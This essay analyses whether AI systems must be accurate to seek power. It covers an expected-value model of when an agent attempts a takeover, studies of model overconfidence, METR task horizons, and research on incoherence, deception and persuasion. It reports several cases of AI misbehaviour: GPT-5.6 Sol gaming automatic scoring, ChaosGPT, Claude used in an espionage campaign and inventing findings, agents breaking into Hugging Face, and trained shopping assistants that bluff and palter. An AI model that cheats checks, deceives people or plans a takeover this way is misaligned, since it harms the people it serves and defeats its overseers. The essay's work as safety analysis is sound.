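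A model may not need to be accurate to seek power. The standard story assumes a system that is both brilliant and accurate, which helps explain why a confident falsehood from a chatbot can look like a refutation. A model that invents court rulings is plainly not the system that story describes.

People can seek power while deceiving themselves. Carlsmith's example is a politician who believes he is running for office to help people but really wants status. His sincerity may help him, because audiences look for signs of lying. Carlsmith thinks training AI systems against lie detectors could have a similar effect, by favouring systems that sincerely but wrongly believe they would never betray anyone. But these are mistakes about one's own motives, and a self-deceived politician can still read the polls correctly. Carlsmith also notes that people often gather power without a clear idea of what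 they want it for. He thinks AI systems might do the same, but warns that reasoning from the human case risks anthropomorphism.

### Acting out a character

A model might also pursue power by imitation. Its training text contains many characters who seize control, including many fictional computers, and a model that predicts text can imitate any of them. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that larger language models, and those with more training on human ratings, were more likely to give answers expressing a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown. Hadshar cautions that models might give such answers merely because their training data contains similar text, and that expressing willingness is not the same as acting.

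The difference between saying and doing is smaller in an agent, because the surrounding program runs the commands that the model writes. If the character would copy its files to another machine, the model's next output may be the command that does so. To write that command, the model has to predict what such a character would do next, which takes knowledge of stories. It doesn't have to judge whether the plan will work. Stories are a poor guide to that anyway, because a fictional takeover succeeds or fails as the plot requires.

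In April 2023 an anonymous user gave a crude version of this role to Auto-GPT, an early program for turning language models into agents. The user named the agent ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and posted about it on Twitter. ChaosGPT was following instructions, so it wasn't seeking power in Carlsmith's sense, which requires the behaviour to arise from problems with the system's objectives. A model that drifted into such a role by itself might not fit his definition either, if it was only playing the part and had no real objective, but that would probably not matter to the owners of any systems it broke into.

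### The decision to attempt

An agent that has a goal and weighs its chances needs a reason to act now rather than later. Suppose seizing power is worth 1 to it, trying and failing is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.3, perhaps because a better opportunity may come along or because the agent gets some of what it wants anyway. The expected value of an attempt then equals the agent's estimate of its chance of success, so it should try if that estimate is above 30%.

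| | Believed chance | Real chance | Decision | Real expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, weak | 5% | 5% | Waits | 0.30 |
| Overconfident, weak | 40% | 5% | Attempts | 0.05 |
| Accurate, strong | 40% | 40% | Attempts | 0.40 |
| Underconfident, strong | 20% | 40% | Waits | 0.30 |

The weak, overconfident agent fails 19 times out of 20 and would have done better to wait. It is bad at gaining power but more likely to try than an accurate agent in the same position. A sceptic who says its poor judgment will make it fail is probably right about any single attempt.

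If 14 such agents each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be slightly over 50%. Real attempts would be less independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and, if they all face the same defences, may all fail for the same reason. The defenders would also have noticed something after the first few attempts.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If failure is worth −1 to the agent, because it loses something it already had, it should try only if its chance of success is above 65%. If waiting is worth 0.5 and failure is worth 0, the threshold is 50%. Either change would stop the overconfident agent in the table. So people can discourage attempts without improving the agent's judgment, by making failure worse for it or waiting better.

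### Whether models overestimate their chances

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave language models a decision with the same structure. Each model played a contractor and was offered nine programming jobs, one at a time. If it accepted a job, it earned $1 for working code and lost $1 for code that failed the tests. It estimated its chance of success with each decision, and it could see how its earlier jobs had gone.

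The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do half of them. They ran 512 trials, one for each possible sequence of nine doable and undoable jobs. A model that accepted every job or declined every job would earn nothing on average, while one that perfectly predicted which jobs it could do would earn $4.50 per trial.

Every model was overconfident, and their average estimates were still above 50% at the ninth contract, after they had seen plenty of failures. Yet their choices were roughly rational given those estimates. For each model, a simple cutoff in stated confidence correctly predicted nearly all of its decisions to accept or decline. The models also behaved as though more money was always better, with some aversion to risk. This fits the calculation above, in which an agent's attempts depend on its own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. However, each model wrote its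 estimate and its decision in the same reply, which may have made the two more consistent.

Some models learned from failure. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet earned more mainly because it declined more contracts; it had not become better at telling which ones it could complete. Suppose a model gains $1 for each contract it completes and loses $1 for each it fails. It can complete 50 of 100 contracts, and 32 of those are among the 50 it is most confident about. It breaks even if it accepts all 100, but earns $14 if it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about.

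Barkan and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. All the models overestimated their success, though most could predict better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, but overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models as they became more capable. On 499 longer tasks that involved fixing bugs in real software, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reason at length did no better than the others on these tasks. The researchers had switched off such reasoning in the contract experiment and on the short tasks, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances.

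They think that models' poor self-knowledge limits the current risk from misalignment in several scenarios where failure has serious consequences, such as acquiring resources or undermining oversight. In a cyberattack, a single failed step can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict its failures is more dangerous. They add that calibration could improve quickly in future models. They seem right that poor self-knowledge makes attempts less likely to succeed, but in the decision above, the same overconfidence also leads to more attempts.

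Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found larger gaps in newer models. They ran three models on 100 difficult software tasks and had each estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. The models made some estimates three-quarters of the way through a task and others when reviewing the finished code.

| | Actual success | Estimate at three-quarters | Estimate after review |
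|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini had the largest gap after review, at 55 points. Its estimates before starting were even worse, averaging 99%. The reviews were also barely better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures. An earlier model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had judged its guesses about strangers' lifespans almost perfectly, so a model that is well calibrated on one subject may not be well calibrated about its own work.

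Three-quarters of the way through its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 was too pessimistic, and it doubted the ones that succeeded nearly as much as the ones that failed. When it reviewed finished code, it was far too optimistic. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their overconfidence by up to 15 points. An agent with Opus's estimates and a threshold of 30% would give up on a job partway through but go ahead if it saw the finished plan. Whether such a model attempts something may therefore depend a good deal on when and how it judges its chances.

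Both studies are about software, and a model might estimate its chances of escaping from a laboratory more cautiously. They also predate the leading models of autumn 2026, which may estimate their own abilities more accurately.

### What early failures would lead to

Overconfident agents would fail early, while they were still weak, which could be good news. Suppose four successive generations of AI systems have a real chance of 1%, 5%, 20% and 40% of taking over, and the threshold for trying is again 30%. Systems that overestimate their chances by 35 points would try in the first generation. Accurate systems would wait until the fourth.

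In this example, overconfidence makes the world safer only if people act on the first failure. If they fix the problem, the overall risk from the overconfident systems is 1%, compared with 40% from the accurate ones. If they do nothing and every generation tries once, the overconfident systems have about a 55% chance of succeeding at some point, assuming the attempts are independent.

Failed attempts to gain power may not put people on guard, since they can disagree about whether an incident was a warning. LeCun, for instance, blamed the Hugging Face break-in on badly designed sandboxes. A long run of clumsy failures might also convince people that such attempts always fail, even though they have only seen what weak systems can do.

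Developers will naturally train a model to stop making the attempts they catch, which can also make later attempts more dangerous. The training might remove the model's tendency to seek power, or it might teach the model to recognise when an attempt is hopeless. These outcomes would look much the same until the model had a good opportunity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began turning down contracts after losing money on some. Its goal throughout was to make a profit, and declining jobs it was likely to fail made it better at that.

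## Errors in long plans

An agent that picks a good moment to act still has to carry out its plan, and in a long plan a small chance of error at each step adds up quickly. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 500 steps right in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Borella's nuclear power plant example is related to this argument, which LeCun has made about language models since 2023. In his version, each token has a small chance *e* of taking an answer off course, so an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

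The multiplication is correct, but it applies only if every error makes the plan fail and errors are independent. Most real tasks meet neither condition.

### When the agent can repair its errors

Suppose the agent still makes a mistake at one step in a hundred, but repairs nine in ten of them before they do harm. The chance of a fatal error at each step falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing all 500 steps rises to 61%.

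| Share of errors caught and repaired | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Half | 8% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 95% |

The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in every row. Fixing nine in ten of them helps it as much as making a tenth as many would, if we ignore the time repairs take and any new mistakes they introduce.

LeCun's formula has the same weakness. If each token had a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be right only 0.7% of the time. Reasoning models often write more than 5,000 tokens on hard math problems and still solve many of them, partly because they go back and correct earlier steps.

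It is also doubtful that errors are independent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models' abilities, runs each agent several times on every task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. But it passes about a third of these tasks every time, fails about a third every time, and has mixed results only on the rest.

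An agent gains less from retrying when it makes the same errors every time. Suppose an agent can recognise its failures and succeeds at half its tasks on the first attempt. If every task were a coin toss, it would almost always succeed within ten attempts. If it instead always succeeds at a third of the tasks, always fails at another third, and has even odds on the rest, ten attempts raise its success rate only to 67%, and a hundred would hardly raise it further. Estimates of the agent's success are therefore too low if they ignore errors that a second attempt would avoid, and too high if they assume retries can fix errors the model makes every time.

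### Checks from outside the model

An agent can catch its errors by observing results that don't depend on what it believes, such as whether a program crashes or a payment arrives. It therefore doesn't have to rely on its own judgement, which may be poor. When Kaddour and colleagues asked models to review finished code, the models were barely better than chance at spotting failures.

Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time and has no idea which of its programs are correct. A set of tests passes all the correct programs and 5% of the faulty ones. If the surrounding software keeps only the programs that pass, about 90% of them will be correct. The model alone still does no better than guessing at telling correct programs from faulty ones, but the model and the tests together do this very well. So premise 3 can be true of a language model but false of an agent built from it.

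The result depends on the quality of the tests. If they passed 30% of the faulty programs, only 59% of the programs kept would be correct. The model also has to write a correct program occasionally, because the tests can only select from the programs it writes.

Some actions can't be checked this way. An agent can run a program a hundred times before relying on it, but it can't rehearse a negotiation with a particular person and then start again. Other checks come too late. A company that builds a factory may wait two years to learn whether its forecast of demand was right, and by then it will have made hundreds of other decisions based on that forecast. An opponent can also fake the result. For example, a security team might let an intruder into a decoy system where every command appears to work.

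A few unchecked steps can matter more than hundreds of checked ones. Suppose perfect checks cover 495 of the 500 steps, and the other five are irreversible. If the agent gets each of those five right 90% of the time, its plan succeeds 59% of the time. If it gets each right 60% of the time, the plan succeeds 8% of the time. Its error rate on the other 495 makes no difference, as long as it can keep retrying them. Premise 2 is much more plausible as a claim about irreversible steps than about plans in general. Any plan for taking power would presumably include some irreversible steps, although nobody knows how many.

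### How long a task agents can finish

METR's tests are the best-known measurements of how agents handle longer tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. This figure measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on tasks the agent can complete.

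Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in early October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

The uncertainty is large. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 50% success and from 27 to 170 minutes at 80%. METR puts a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are that long.

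The gap between the two columns is a problem for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised on an important job. It also counts against the simple model of compounding errors, in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task. Under that model, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, which for Opus 4.6 would be nearly four hours, but the measured figure is 70 minutes. Opus 4.6 fails more of the short tasks than a constant risk would predict, given how many long ones it completes. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Opus 4.6 fails some tasks for reasons other than their length.

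A statistical re-analysis of 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), supports this. It finds that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made much less progress than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

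METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. This is unfortunate because an agent would need reliability closer to 99% for steps it can't repeat.

#### When the agent cheats

METR's tasks have outside checks, in the form of automatic scoring. In June 2026 its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how such checks can go wrong. The model often *cheated*, meaning that it tried to get a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

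| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks, where the result matters most.

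An agent can learn from an automatic check whether it has passed, but this shows whether it has done the job only if there is no other way to pass. An agent that wants the score succeeds when it cheats, even though it fails the people who rely on its work, and cheating may require an accurate picture of how the scoring works.

#### Messier work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and acknowledges that most jobs are not like this. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests.

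OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its staff's own research tasks without help:

| Human time required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's agents in October therefore had less than an even chance of completing two-to-four-hour tasks, although METR had estimated that a model from February had an even chance on twelve-hour ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark the results.

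Naam's criticism seems fair, but OpenAI's figures don't fit steady compounding either. Tasks in the second row take about twice as long as those in the first. If errors compounded steadily, an agent that succeeded at 46% of the shorter tasks would succeed at about 21% of the longer ones (0.46 squared), but the estimate is 35%. The two rows may contain different kinds of work, and success rates vary widely by kind. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

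METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

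One likely reason is that developers also use outside checks in training. They can automatically reward a model for a working program or a correct proof, but they have much more difficulty rewarding a good choice of research direction, whose results may take years to appear. Models therefore get less practice at the kinds of decisions that agents must also make without outside checks.

### Running a vending machine

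Some errors persist even though a check is available. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500. Each model had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Each decision was easy, but a run could last months of simulated time, so the test mainly measured whether the model could keep track of its business.

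Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, ending with about $2,200 in cash and inventory. The one person who tried the task ended with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet ended with less than it started with. In one run it assumed an order had arrived when it hadn't, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It eventually decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime.

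Sonnet could have settled the question by checking what was in storage, but it instead built one false explanation on another. Every model in the study had some runs that went wrong, often because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it seldom recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

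The errors here compounded in a worse way than the 99% calculation describes, because the first mistake made later ones more likely. An agent needs to notice when its plan isn't working and then doubt the belief that caused the failure. Williamson's burglar had a similar problem when he found nothing under the bed.

Later models did better on a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, which runs for a simulated year and includes delivery problems and suppliers who try to overcharge. Gemini 3 Pro ended with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. These agents could stay in business for a year, but they made far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy would earn.

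### An espionage campaign with invented findings

A real operation can also work around a model's false statements. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude in a spying campaign to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the group. It estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

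Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The human operators had to check its results, and Anthropic said this was still an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

The campaign still succeeded against a small number of its targets. Login details can be checked by trying to log in with them. The supposed discoveries were harder to check automatically, because someone had to know that the information was already public. The attackers, unlike the builders of Borella's power plant, could also fail at most of their targets and still succeed.

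Anthropic's account is evidence about a team of people and software, in which the people supplied some of the judgement that the model lacked. Anthropic also released few technical details, so outsiders could not verify much of it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face the following July had no team of human hackers to check their claims. Invented findings make an attack less efficient, but they do not reliably prevent it.

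### Whether failures follow a pattern

A model can fail at a long task because it consistently does the wrong thing, or because it does something different every time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2023 that most fears of takeover assume the first kind of failure, in which a very capable system relentlessly pursues a wrong goal. He suspected that more intelligent systems usually behave less coherently, and called such behaviour a "hot mess". To test this, he asked some researchers to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by how well a consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

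The survey had only 11 raters, who disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. He also pointed out that a system could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. For example, a system with 4 units of ability that applies 80% of them coherently has an effective ability of 3.2, while one with 10 units that applies half of them coherently has 5.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with measurements. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

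*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what the paper calls *error-incoherence*. Suppose the right answer is 100:

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
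| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

For multiple-choice questions, the paper uses a version of this formula that works with probabilities. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate a simple procedure that moves step by step towards a target.

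Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, which alone could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but more of their error came from variance.

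Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Among the small imitation models, bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so the larger models had learned where the target was but could not move toward it consistently.

When researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. A larger reasoning budget also helped slightly for most models.

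Hägele and colleagues conclude in a blog post that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still worry about AI that coherently pursues a goal its developers trained it to pursue but chose badly.

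#### Objections to the hot-mess findings

Critics objected first to the definition. Error-incoherence is a share of the error, so it ignores how much error there is. A model that fails once in a million attempts scores the maximum of 1 if its failures are random, but nobody would call it a hot mess. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) ran made-up answers through the original code. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

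This could also make larger models look less consistent than they are. A weak model gives the same wrong answer to some questions every time, which lowers the share of its error that is scatter. A stronger model gets those questions right, so its share is higher even if it changes its answers less often. Graham and colleagues re-analysed the original data with four more common measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. They found that the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest, even on the hardest questions. The claim that larger models are sometimes less consistent therefore seems to depend heavily on the choice of measure.

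Graham and colleagues asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models 175 clear questions, 20 times each. The models averaged only 1.06 incompatible positions per question. But they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and results from short questions are weak evidence about a plan with 500 steps.

The other main criticism concerns the finding about length. A short line of reasoning may justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could plausibly lead to any of them. In that case, longer attempts would produce more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Splitting the attempts at each question into halves doesn't rule this out, so the experiments show a correlation but don't establish that long reasoning makes a model less coherent.

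The authors accepted part of the first criticism. They agreed that "coherence" had misleading associations and revised the blog post to say that they measure only the makeup of a model's errors, not how many it makes. They stood by the finding about length and argued that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. They also maintained that scattered failures would be reassuring, because a model that strayed from its intended goal would be less likely to do so in the same direction each time.

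Scattered errors make a long campaign by many copies of one model somewhat less worrying, but they are also the easiest errors to remove. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are random, the majority of three attempts is right about 90% of the time. Voting does not help a model that repeats the same errors. An agent with high error-incoherence could therefore become much more reliable wherever it can compare several attempts before acting. Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical for many real-world actions, which an agent cannot undo and try again.

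## Deceiving and persuading people without regard for truth

A program with a serious bug fails no matter what its author believes, but a false sentence can be as persuasive as a true one. People control most of what a power-seeking system would try to get, such as money, passwords and permission to keep running, and an agent might talk them into providing it. If it can do that without being able to tell true from false, premise 2 fails for at least part of a takeover.

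### Liars and bullshitters

In *On Bullshit* (1988, first published in 1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit. A liar tries to make someone believe what he himself thinks is false. "It is impossible for someone to lie unless he thinks he knows the truth," Frankfurt wrote (quoted in Ed Batista's 2020 blog post of the same title). An article on Frankfurt in Prospect points out that a liar therefore relies on the distinction between true and false as much as an honest speaker does.

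A deceiver also needs to be right about what is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner wants to send his captors on a pointless search, so he tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. But the comrade has just moved to the cemetery, and the soldiers find him there and shoot him.

A bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense, doesn't care whether what he says is true. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. He has no idea whether this is true, and the town may owe everything to its natural resources. He wants the audience to think he is speaking sincerely. According to the passage of Frankfurt's essay reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, such a speaker misrepresents what he is up to, though his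 statements may be true.

Frankfurt thought this made bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies. A writer in the Dublin Review of Books doubted this, asking what could be more dangerous than an inveterate liar. For takeover, it matters more that lying and bullshitting need different abilities. A system that could not tell true from false at all would be a hopeless liar, but it might be a good bullshitter if it knew what people like to hear.

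### Whether chatbots are bullshitters

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, published the paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model tries to perceive the world and occasionally fails. In their view, a model produces convincing text in the same way whether the text is true or false.

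"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes *hard* bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from *soft* bullshit, which is not. It argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, which aims at sounding like a person rather than at being accurate. The paper makes the charge of hard bullshit more tentatively, because that charge depends on controversial views about whether a model can intend anything.

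Critics reply that the charge is a category error, because Frankfurt was describing people who could care about the truth and don't. Fisher argues that if a model has no mental states, it isn't clear that it can be indifferent, or even that it can *say* anything. The wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* similarly objects that Frankfurt's idea presupposes a speaker who can have beliefs. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, argues more broadly that the Glasgow paper misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology.

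Fisher's solution is to define bullshitting without mentioning attitudes. By her definition, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a claim that it has not first assessed for truth. She argues that models can do this but don't have to. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond in front of photographers. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying that it knew of no such incident. She can't say what had changed, but the second answer looks like it came from a system that checks whether its claims are true.

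A reader sees the same sentence whether a model's indifference to truth is an attitude or the lack of one, so the distinction makes little difference to them. It matters more whether the model had information that could have corrected the sentence. Fisher's definition covers both cases, because a model can leave a claim unchecked whether or not it was able to check it.

### Measuring indifference

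Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference separately from ignorance. They compare two numbers for each statement. The first, *p*, is the model's belief, which they estimate from the probability it gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question. The second, *y*, is 1 if the model claims in conversation that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Their *Bullshit Index* is

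*BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|*

where *r* is the correlation between belief and claim. The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't count. For example, suppose that four speakers all give the same four statements the following probabilities, and each then says yes or no to them:

| Speaker | Believes 90% | Believes 90% | Believes 10% | Believes 10% | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0 |
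| Consistent liar | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Keen salesman | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.42 |
| Indifferent | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 |

The liar scores 0, as Frankfurt would expect, because his claims depend on his beliefs as closely as the sincere speaker's do. A speaker who is wrong about everything but reports his beliefs faithfully also scores 0, since the index doesn't measure accuracy.

Liang and colleagues used it to study training on human ratings. The model played a shopping assistant. The customer could see only the prices of three products and wanted one with a particular feature. In one set of tests, the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product: that it had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. They compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. One of them, Llama-3-8b, said that the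 product had the feature this often:

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases were equally common, the assistant would have had evidence for 73% of its yes answers before the training and 39% afterwards. The Bullshit Index also rose, by 0.285 on its scale from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. Someone who read only the sales talk might easily have concluded that the assistant couldn't tell which products had the feature.

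These models were small and trained to please customers immediately, so the size of the effect may differ in leading systems. With a wider range of assistant roles, the same kind of training raised the rates of four types of misleading language by only about 8 to 10 percentage points each. The measure of belief is another answer from the model, which is weaker evidence than a probe of its internal activations. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence that a model can make a false claim while having better information available.

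The training was meant to earn high satisfaction ratings, and afterwards more than 80% of the assistant's answers got the top rating. The assistant bluffed most often when it had no information at all, so it didn't need to know the facts to make a confident sales pitch.

However, the most harmful tactic did depend on the truth. *Paltering* means using literally true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. To do this on purpose, a speaker has to know which truth to leave out. After the training, the loss to customers associated with paltering nearly doubled, and it became the worst of the four types.

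### Persuasion in a single conversation

The largest study of political persuasion by AI suggests that accuracy matters little to how persuasive a model is in a short chat. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers also rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

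The most effective instruction was to give the other person lots of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. The models made more claims when told to give facts and evidence, and conversations with more claims generally changed opinions more.

Overall, 81% of the claims were rated as accurate, but many of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Only 62% of the March version's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

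However, Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that falsehoods are not more persuasive than truths. When they told one model to make up information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But false claims also didn't add persuasive power across all the conditions once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. A model under pressure to produce more facts seems to run short of true ones and add false ones, and its listeners hardly react to the difference.

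Giving models information about the listener, such as their existing opinion, age and politics, also increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. So a model could persuade someone in a short conversation without reliable facts or detailed knowledge of that person.

A model can become more persuasive without learning anything about the issue. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists several advantages that AI persuaders have over people: they don't get tired or worry about their reputations, and they can write many replies and pick the most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the last of these by training a second model to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, it chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 drafts. This made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Like software tests that select working programs,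 this filter selected persuasive replies, regardless of whether they were true.

#### Against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, since revised) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers randomly assigned each person to chat by text with an AI model, a human persuader or, for comparison, a model discussing something neutral, without saying whether the partner was human. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues themselves, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

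| Opponent | AI's advantage (points on a 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

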